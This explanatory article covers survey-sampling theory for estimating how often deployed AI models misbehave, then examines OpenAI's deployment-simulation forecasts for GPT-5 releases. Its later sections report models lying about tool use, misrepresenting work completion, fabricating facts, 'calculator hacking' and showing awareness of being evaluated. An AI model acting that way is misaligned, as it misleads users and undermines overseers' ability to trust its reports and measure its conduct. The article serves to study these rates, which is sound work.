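# Sampling real-world interactions to estimate how often deployed AI models show a given behaviour

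## Populations, sampling frames and inclusion probabilities

Estimating how often a deployed AI model behaves in a particular way is a problem in survey sampling, the branch of statistics that infers the properties of a whole population from a part of it. The behaviour may be a false statement to a user, an image that the developer's rules forbid, or an ignored instruction. Tests with invented prompts can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but not how often it occurs in real use, because nobody knows how closely the prompts resemble what people type. That requires real interactions, and a popular model has far more of them than anyone can read, so analysts examine a sample and infer the overall frequency from what they find and how the sample was selected.

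The question "how often does this model deceive people?" can't be answered without specifying a unit and a target population. The unit is the thing one counts. If a model deceives people in 1% of replies, somebody who gets fifty replies a week will encounter a deception about every two weeks. A model that deceives people in 1% of conversations, or deceives 1% of users, is much more honest. Cases cluster within conversations and users, so simple division can't convert one rate into another. The target population is all the interactions about which the developer claims the rate, such as every reply in the consumer app during October. Adding the replies that businesses obtained that month by connecting their own software to the model could make the rate quite different. The rate may also vary by month, since developers update models and people change what they ask for.

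The grader, the person or AI model that decides whether a sampled unit shows the behaviour, also needs a written definition of deception that settles whether honest mistakes or flattering answers count. Without one, prevalence, the share of units in the target population that show the behaviour, has no meaning. A related choice is the denominator, the number of units in which the behaviour could have occurred. For example, a model can falsely report that it ran a test only where it had a tool for running tests, so counting every recipe request in the denominator gives a lower rate for the same conduct.

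### Frames and chances of selection

A sampling frame is the list or procedure used to draw units from the population. For a developer, the obvious frame is the log of stored conversations. Each unit i has an inclusion probability, πᵢ, which is its chance of entering the sample under the procedure in use. Drawing n units at random from a list of N gives every unit a probability of n/N. If the analyst splits the list into groups, or strata, and draws separately within each, a unit's probability depends on its stratum. A system can also use Poisson sampling, in which it selects each conversation independently with a set probability as the conversation ends, so the sample size varies from one run to the next.

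Design-based inference treats the known procedure that drew the sample as the only source of randomness. Every unit in the target population must have a nonzero chance of selection, and the analyst must know that chance for each unit drawn. The chances need not be equal. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) describes two common ways in which some units end up with no chance of selection. The frame may miss people, as when a web survey covers a population in which some households have no internet, or a rule may deliberately exclude units above or below some size. Similarly, a log that drops temporary chats is an incomplete frame, and an analyst who skips all conversations of fewer than three turns is applying a size cut-off.

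Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, adds that in real surveys every sampled unit must respond and the analysis must use weights to correct for unequal chances of selection. Nonresponse can also occur with conversations. A user may delete one after it is sampled but before it is graded, or an attached file needed to grade it may be gone.

Statisticians took more than half a century to reach this position. In 1895 Anders Kiær, the first director of Norway's statistics office, argued before the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen part of a population could replace a full count, and the response was mostly hostile. By the mid-1920s the Institute accepted samples, and treated random selection and the deliberate choice of typical groups as equally good. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani deliberately chose 29 of the 214 districts in Italy's 1921 census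 to match the country's averages on seven characteristics. The sample matched those averages well, but often matched poorly on everything else. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this failure to argue for random selection within strata. He reserved the word "representative" for methods that let one calculate the accuracy of the result "whatever the unknown properties of the population". To express that accuracy he introduced the confidence interval, a range computed by a rule that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. He also dropped the requirement that all units have an equal chance of selection, as Rao and Fuller (2017) recount in *Sample survey theory and methods*. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out the theory of unequal chances for draws with replacement in 1943, and R. D. Narain published the general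 estimator in 1951. It is now named after Horvitz and Thompson, who presented it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952).

### The two estimators

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each sampled unit by one over its inclusion probability:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the sampled units

Here yᵢ is 1 if unit i shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Dividing the total by N, the population size, gives the prevalence. In *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, Brewer (2014) imagines a statistician telling each sampled unit that, because it had a one in ten chance of being selected, the statistician will assume the population contains it and nine others like it.

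Dividing each sampled value by its unit's inclusion probability and summing the results gives an unbiased estimate of the population total. Unit i enters the sample with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum when it does, so on average over all possible samples it adds πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. A unit with πᵢ = 0 never adds anything, and no weight on the other units makes up for it. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) explains that this estimator was important because it showed that estimates can be unbiased even when inclusion probabilities are unequal, provided they are known and above zero. This freed statisticians to invent other designs.

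The Hájek estimator, after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, replaces the population size with an estimate of it from the same sample:

estimated prevalence = (Σ yᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ (Σ 1 / πᵢ), both summed over the sampled units

The Hájek estimator is the weighted count of sampled units with the behaviour divided by the weighted count of all sampled units. It does not require N, and it requires the inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor, because a factor that multiplies every πᵢ cancels. A researcher outside the company who knows only that long posts were twice as likely to be sampled as short ones can therefore estimate the share of posts with the behaviour, but not the total number.

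For example, a log for one month holds 900 chat conversations and 100 agent conversations, in which the model works through a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An analyst draws 90 at random from each group, and the grader finds the behaviour in 3 of the sampled chats and 36 of the sampled agent conversations.

| | Chat | Agent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
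| Sampled | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Sampled cases | 3 | 36 | 39 |
| Weighted cases | 3/0.1 = 30 | 36/0.9 = 40 | 70 |

The raw share is 39 out of 180, or 21.7%, which is three times too high because agent conversations make up half the sample but only a tenth of the log. The weighted estimate is 70 conversations out of 1,000, or 7%. The Hájek estimate is also 7%, because the weights in a stratified sample always add up to the population size (Han and Wellner, 2019, *Complex Sampling Designs*).

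The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates can differ under other designs. Suppose the analyst had tossed a weighted coin for each conversation, with the same chances, and had ended up with 81 chats and 90 agent conversations, again with 3 and 36 cases. The weights now add up to 810 + 100 = 910. Horvitz–Thompson still divides 70 by 1,000 and gives 7%, while Hájek divides by 910 and gives 7.7%. If every conversation in the log had shown the behaviour, Horvitz–Thompson would have put the prevalence at 91%, because the coin tosses yielded too few chats, and Hájek would have put it at 100%. Many analysts prefer Hájek because Horvitz–Thompson is sensitive to chance in this way. Hájek is slightly biased, but *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size and that the overall error is often smaller. However, the bias can be large where the weights and the behaviour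 are strongly related, and *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) cautions that the reduction in variance is common but not guaranteed.

An unbiased estimator is right on average over all the samples that could have been drawn, but it can be far off for the sample in hand. Debabrata Basu illustrated this in 1971 with a story about a circus, which *Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) cites as a warning about the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The circus owner wants the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw and gives Sambo a 99 in 100 chance of selection and each of the others 1 in 4,900. Sambo is drawn, and the unbiased estimate for the whole herd is his weight times 100/99, roughly the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked the giant Jumbo, the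 estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The Hájek estimate of the mean, multiplied by 50, gives 50 times Sambo's weight, as the owner had planned. Unequal chances help when they follow the quantity being measured, which is why people looking for rare behaviour give a higher chance of selection to the conversations more likely to show it.

### How far off the estimate may be

The variance of the Horvitz–Thompson total depends on pairs of units:

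variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ), summed over all pairs in the population

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability that units i and j both enter the sample, and πᵢᵢ = πᵢ. We can estimate the variance of the estimated prevalence without bias from the sample if every pair of units has some chance of being sampled together. Taking every hundredth conversation from a log violates this condition, because neighbouring conversations are never sampled together. Dagdoug and Haziza mention this kind of systematic sampling as the notable exception among standard designs. The estimated prevalence is still unbiased, but the sample no longer gives an unbiased estimate of its variance.

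When units enter the sample independently, as with the coin tosses, the cross terms are zero and the variance is Σ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ. A case with an inclusion probability of 0.1 adds 9 to the variance, about eighty times the 0.11 added by a case with a probability of 0.9.

The stratified sample in the table is similarly lopsided, with 99% of the estimated variance coming from the chats. One more case among the sampled chats would have raised the estimate from 70 conversations to 80, while one more among the sampled agent conversations would have raised it only to 71. The standard error is about 16 conversations, or 1.6 percentage points, and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.8% to 10.2%. Strictly, the 95% is how often this method would produce an interval containing the true rate over repeated samples, not the probability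 that this particular interval contains it. Brewer points out that one can sometimes see that a particular sample is odd and guess that its interval is less reliable than the 95% suggests.

Three chat cases are also too few for the textbook 95% confidence interval to be reliable. For n independent draws with equal chances and an observed share p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the textbook interval, or Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 standard errors. For 3 cases in 90 chats, it runs from −0.4% to 7.0%, even though prevalence cannot be negative. With no cases, the standard error and the width of the interval are both zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the behaviour never happens.

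Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to test confidence intervals for language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes from 3 to 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The textbook 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer. Their true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but prevalence studies mostly concern rates close to zero, where the textbook formula performs worse. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 units has a 37% chance of containing no cases. The interval then shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so its actual coverage cannot exceed 63%.

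Edwin Wilson published a better interval than the textbook formula's in 1927. It contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. For 3 cases in 90, it runs from 1.1% to 9.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one, and find the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval needlessly wide. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favours the Agresti–Coull interval but treats all the alternatives to the textbook formula as reasonable. Dropping the textbook formula matters far more than which alternative replaces it.

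For a sample without a single case there is a shortcut that needs no software. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three: no cases in n draws puts the upper 95% limit near 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who read, or report, complication rates of zero, and gave it for samples above 30. (It is a one-sided limit. A two-sided exact interval, which sets aside 2.5% at each end, reaches to about 3.7/n.)

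Under this rule, a grader who reads 3,000 randomly drawn conversations and finds no cases can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to ten thousand cases daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million graded conversations. The rule also assumes that every conversation had the same chance of being sampled. If the 180 conversations in the worked example had contained no cases, the rule would give an upper limit of 3/180, or 1.7%, which is 17 conversations in the log. But the 90 sampled chats alone would allow a rate of up to 3/90 among the 900 chats, which is 30 conversations. The limit also depends on how many cases the grader detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients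 the trial followed, before they accept a zero. If the grader misses half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Randomness from the design or from a model

Nothing so far has required an assumption about why some conversations show the behaviour, because whether each of the 1,000 conversations shows it is fixed and only the draw is random. Model-based inference relies instead on assumptions about how the data arose, and analysts use it when nobody controlled the selection. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, describe the randomness in model-based inference as coming from "largely allegorical notions", such as an infinite population from which the real one was drawn.

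The two approaches may also estimate different quantities. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) distinguishes the mean of a fixed, finite population from the mean of a distribution assumed to have generated it. If a developer grades every October conversation without error, it has no design-based uncertainty about October. It is still uncertain about the AI model's underlying tendency to show the behaviour, and therefore about November. Estimating either from the October data requires a statistical model.

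For two decades after official statisticians accepted Neyman's ideas, random sampling had no serious rival. In 1970 Richard Royall proposed a return to prediction. Under his approach, a statistician might assume that the quantity of interest is proportional to something already known for every unit, estimate the ratio from the sample, and use it to predict the units outside the sample. The inclusion probabilities are not used. Royall's school thought this was proper, since the person who designs the sample chooses those probabilities and they carry no information about the population. In 1983 Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping responded by constructing a departure from Royall's model so small that most checks would miss it, and showed that it substantially distorted the conclusions. Brewer answers on Royall's behalf that a sample balanced to resemble the population would have avoided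 the distortion. His own view is that a model is worth using when the sample is small, but that beyond some sample size the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is more efficient unless the model is exactly right.

An estimate can use a model without assuming that the model is accurate. Suppose an automatic classifier has checked all 1,000 conversations in the log and flagged 100. The careful grader has read only the 180 sampled conversations, and found that the classifier raised five false alarms and missed one case among them. All six errors were in chats, where each sampled conversation represents ten, so the corrected total is 100 − 50 + 10 = 60. Dagdoug and Haziza call such estimators model-assisted. These estimators are unbiased however bad the classifier is, because the weighted sample removes its errors on average. A good classifier makes the corrections small and the result more precise. The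 estimate differs from the earlier 70 because the sample happened to contain more than its share of flagged conversations, as the count over the full log shows. The correction step requires a random sample.

A non-probability sample is one whose inclusion probabilities are unknown, such as a set of conversations that users chose to donate. The analyst can model the behaviour and predict it for users who donated nothing, or model the selection and estimate the missing inclusion probabilities from information recorded for both donors and non-donors. De Waal and Scholtus list both approaches and a combination of them. All of them need an assumption such as that donated conversations resemble other conversations of the same topic, length and language. The analyst cannot confirm this from the donated conversations. If users withhold embarrassing conversations and the behaviour occurs mostly in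 those, the estimate will be too low but will still look precise.

### Coverage error and how to look for it

Coverage error arises because part of the target population has no chance of selection. Its size for a prevalence follows from simple algebra:

coverage error = share of units missing × (rate among the covered − rate among the missing)

Suppose the rates in the worked example are exactly right and the frame omits agent conversations, which make up 10% of the log. The behaviour appears in 3.3% of the covered conversations and 40% of the missing ones, so the analyst reports 3.3% when the true rate is 7%, an error of −3.7 percentage points. Reading all 900 chats instead of 90 would not change this error. An analyst who knows only that a tenth of the log is missing can bound the true rate by supposing that none or all of the missing conversations show the behaviour, which here gives bounds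 of 3% and 13%. The analyst can instead claim a rate for chats only. Aronow and colleagues allow such trimming, provided it is understood to change the target population and therefore the quantity being estimated.

The classic warning is the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine mailed ten million questionnaires to people on lists of telephone subscribers, car owners and registered voters, and two million came back. The replies gave Alf Landon 57% of the vote, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Kalton explains that much of the gap came from the upper-class bias of the lists and of those who replied. In 2017, Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick reweighted the replies using respondents' reported 1932 votes. Their estimate correctly had Roosevelt winning, but with far less than his actual share.

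Gaps in a sample can't be detected from the sample alone, so checks need outside information. One of three standard checks is to compare weighted totals with known ones. If the company's billing records show how many conversations took place in Spanish, the weighted sample should reproduce that number within its margin of error. The total must not have been used in the design, because a stratified sample reproduces the sizes of its own strata whatever else is wrong with it. Disagreement is strong evidence of a fault, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the sample of Italian districts matched on seven averages and still fit poorly on other measures.

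Another way to check the frame's coverage is to compare it with a second source. Suppose an independent panel of users has recorded 200 conversations with the model, and the frame contains 150 of them. The frame then covers roughly three quarters of the population, and the 50 missing conversations may show what it leaves out. This estimate holds only if the panel and the frame do not miss the same groups. If neither includes teenagers, for example, the estimate will be too high.

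The remaining check is to search the frame for conversations known to exist. A researcher can create these by talking to the model through the app, by voice, in temporary mode and through the business interface. If none of twenty temporary chats appears in the frame, it omits most or all chats of that kind. Finding all twenty is weaker evidence of full coverage, because the frame could still be missing up to 14% of temporary chats (with 95% confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three).

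### What kind of access an investigator has

Who can satisfy the two conditions depends mostly on access. A developer with full logs, or someone it gives access to them, can choose and record the inclusion probability of each logged conversation. Coverage remains a problem because the logs omit deleted chats, conversations from customers whose contracts forbid retention, and conversations with models that run on other people's machines.

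Volunteered data have no sampling frame for the whole population and no known inclusion probabilities, so estimating a rate for that population requires a model of who volunteers. The data can be plentiful and detailed, but volume does not remove the need for this model. The *Literary Digest* poll received a very large number of replies and still predicted the wrong winner of the 1936 US presidential election.

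A public feed, such as the posts that a model's account publishes on a social network, can support design-based inference about public posts if the platform lets a researcher draw them with known probabilities. The same model's private outputs have no chance of being drawn, so any claim that includes them needs an assumption about how the model behaves in private.

When researchers can access a collection only by searching it, they have no list to sample from. An item's chance of being sampled depends on how many queries match it and how high the search engine ranks it, so items that match many queries will appear far too often in a naive sample. The researchers have to work out this chance afterwards for each item they find, and their estimate excludes items that no query returns.

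Reports alone cover only the cases that somebody noticed and thought worth mentioning. They provide no denominator, and nobody knows what fraction of cases was reported. Drug safety researchers have faced this problem for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reporting rates to assign a frequency to a side effect. When a side effect is first detected after a drug is on the market, the guidance recommends basing its frequency on the trials in which nobody saw it, using three divided by the number of patients in those trials. This can overstate the side effect's frequency, as the same article acknowledges.

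## Uniform samples from a developer's own logs: OpenAI's GPT-5 deployments

The company that stores the conversations is in the best position to sample them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used its logs to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and to check the forecast against real traffic after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation. It reports results from four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

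### From a logged message to a forecast

The researchers start with stored conversations between users and the current deployed model. They sample user messages uniformly, so every eligible message is equally likely to be chosen. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count how many of the new replies show each known kind of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit searches for kinds that nobody has listed yet. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers draw a uniform sample of its real traffic and run the same graders with the same instructions.

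With equal inclusion probabilities, the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimates both reduce to the share of sampled replies that show the behaviour. That share is enough for the check after release, but the forecast requires further assumptions. Replaying December's messages through a new model gives a design-based estimate of how that model would have answered that month's messages. Using this estimate as a rate for March assumes that people will send similar messages in March and that the model behaves the same way in the simulation as in the app.

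The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model, so the method could miss problems that build up over many exchanges with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Small differences in how a sample is drawn can change what the rate means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its testing of a later model, describes drawing conversations uniformly and having the new model rewrite the final reply in each. The wording may be loose, but taken literally it describes a different design. A conversation with forty replies would have the same chance of selection as one with two, and only the last reply in each could be sampled. The result would be a rate among last replies, although the card reports it per conversation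 turn. If people tend to leave after a bad answer, that rate would be higher than the rate among all replies.

For GPT-5.4, the graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern forbidden content or the mishandling of vulnerable users, such as sexual content, extremism and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty. The grader for each category is GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, with a fixed prompt. Some definitions are narrow. A reply counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, that it is not true. Honest mistakes do not count, and a grader that cannot see the chain of thought is unlikely to be able to tell them from fabrications.

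The rates describe what the model writes, which is not always what reaches the user. OpenAI expects fewer violations in the actual product because the simulation leaves out the other safeguards around the model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

### How close the forecasts came

The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's rates by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They then graded real GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March 2026, the second and third weeks after release. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

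| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Forecast off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

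The last column is the symmetric multiplicative error, the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller. Forecasts of half and double the true rate both score 2. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers replace the rate K/N, for K cases in N replies, with (K + ½)/(N + 1), a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5× over all the releases.

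The simulation forecast the new rate of lying about tools to within 5% of the actual rate, even though the rate had tripled between models. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but the rate rose. The error on calculator hacking is too large to be explained by sampling chance. OpenAI's sample contained about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies, when the actual rate should have produced about 70.

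Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate strongly with the real rates. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. Correlation also doesn't detect constant bias. Forecasts that were all exactly ten times too high would still have a correlation of 1.

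A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's "challenging prompts" predicted the direction of change. The challenging prompts are real prompts chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. They cover nine categories of forbidden content, giving 27 comparisons across three changes of model. In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. For the full set of categories, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

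The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five comparisons. Three of them were about extremism, where the challenging prompts had drawn no violations from either model. That counted as a wrong answer, though it is closer to no answer. The result still favours the simulation, because a test set that always returns zero is of little use for forecasting. But 13 comparisons are few, and most come from releases whose real rates the researchers already had. A developer also can't tell whether the 92% applies to a new forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will have changed by a factor of 1.5.

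### Does it beat assuming that nothing changes?

The most demanding comparison was with the rates of the previous model. For this the researchers scored each forecast by its binomial negative log-likelihood, a measure of how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of cases among N sampled real replies. The loss is lowest when p equals the observed share q = K/N. When both rates are small, a forecast's loss exceeds this minimum by about q ln(q/p) + p − q. For a miss by a given factor, this excess grows with the rate, so a moderate miss on a common behaviour can add more to the loss than a huge miss on a rare one. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and added about 0.00105, while the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and added about 0.00073.

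Williams and colleagues write that they care mainly about large multiplicative errors, but chose this score for the tests because ratios are poorly suited to statistical testing. The choice is defensible, since the score rewards an honest forecast and matches how the data arose. With this score, however, a few common kinds of dishonesty determine the result, and extremism hardly affects it.

By this score the simulation beat GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The researchers tested the average difference in loss with a sign-flip test, which assumes that if neither forecast is better, each category's difference is equally likely to favour either one. They computed the average under every possible assignment of signs, and 66% of the results favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did (p = 0.66), which is no evidence that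 the simulation was better. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and better on lying about tools, and these three categories account for nearly all of the total difference.

The simulation's multiplicative error was smaller than that of the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 other categories. OpenAI's summary reports the comparison only for the categories with large changes. Safety reviewers most need accurate forecasts for those categories, but selecting them guarantees that a forecast of "no change" is badly wrong. The simulation seems able to detect some large changes that the old rates cannot, but it adds errors of its own when rates change little between releases.

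### The preregistration and its corrections

Researchers preregister a study by publicly filing their predictions and tests before they see the results, so that they can't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Williams and colleagues filed theirs on 6 March 2026. They say this was before the model's release, though the system card is dated 5 March. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April.

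The team found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better by comparison. An error in the code had worsened the forecasts from the challenging prompts. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a poor predictor of the later rate of 322.3.

| Forecasts | Simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
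|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The researchers say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they fixed the inputs after seeing the answers. The rival method was also not strong. To turn scores on the challenging prompts into rates, they fitted a straight line for each category, on logarithmic scales, to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

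The revision did not improve every forecast. In March, OpenAI had estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The more realistic simulation lowered this estimate to 36.5, but the real rate was 63.4. Without the registration, readers would have seen only the final forecasts and could not have known how much the comparison depended on late changes.

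### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because people send different messages to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Apart from sampling noise, any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the mix of messages are the same. They then measured the effect of the messages by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes with its simulated replies to prefixes from its own conversations. The ratios from these two comparisons multiply to give the full error, so if the environment halves a rate and the older messages double it, the forecast will match the real rate despite both errors.

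The environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main fault was that their software generated replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

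However, the messages do change over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the change of model mattered more in the categories whose rates changed most. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation comes from users. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period of past traffic and later concluded that the most recent data might have worked better.

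OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the pipeline experimental and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes and compared the results. Any distortion that multiplies both models' rates equally cancels out of the ratio, but a distortion that affects only one model remains. For example, a model may use a particular tool differently in simulation than in deployment, as calculator hacking illustrates.

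By July the median error from the environment was down to 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour on GPT-5.5. OpenAI plotted these errors against the range that sampling noise alone would produce nine times in ten. Most of the errors for forbidden content were consistent with noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were not. OpenAI also tested each category for a change between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of tests. It named four categories with statistically significant changes, but with around twenty categories, chance alone would produce up to two on average.

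According to the same card, the forecasts for GPT-5.5 could not be checked fairly because the pipeline had changed too much after they were made. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only one of these releases for which OpenAI fixed a full set of forecasts without seeing the outcome and then published the comparison. A single test of this kind is limited evidence for a method that now informs release decisions.

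### Whether the model can tell

If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, a simulation that looks like a test will underestimate how often the model misbehaves. Replayed conversations show few signs of being tests, since a real person wrote the messages for their own purposes. To check this with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% for conventional test sets, which it recognised mainly by obvious formatting such as exam-style questions. The mislabelled real conversations largely came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

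Reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model appeared in 0.12% of GPT-5.2's real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and between 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. Test recognition is therefore probably a minor source of error for ordinary chat.

The evidence is less reassuring for agents. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and an untested model with access to real tools could delete real files. To forecast behaviour without that risk, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. In June, a judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

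OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied this method to 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The judge picked Astra's simulated continuation as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was 57% after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had voiced suspicion. This makes it less likely that voiced suspicion explains the improvement, but suspicion that a model does not write down still could. The June finding that models rarely recognise replayed traffic as a test holds for GPT-5.2 in chat, and newer agents would need to be measured separately.

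### What the logs leave out

Williams and colleagues sampled only part of ChatGPT's traffic. They excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, conversations by employees, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. They also excluded Codex, the API (through which other companies' software calls the models), and conversations with file attachments, which their pipeline could not process. They state that their rates best represent this filtered traffic, and the rates have no coverage error as estimates for it. If the rates are used as estimates for GPT-5.4 in general, the coverage error depends on the share of replies left out and the rate among those replies, neither of which the paper reports.

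The direction of the error probably depends on the behaviour. People who want sexual material, or who want to discuss suicide or a crime, have an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or to refuse the use of their data, so leaving them out would make the rates for those categories too low. But some of the people who refuse may be careful professionals with harmless requests, and leaving them out would make the rates too high. So would leaving out Enterprise, where employees use accounts that their employer controls. The estimated rate for forbidden content as a whole could therefore be too high or too low. API traffic could move it either way, since it includes both invoice processing and companion chatbots.

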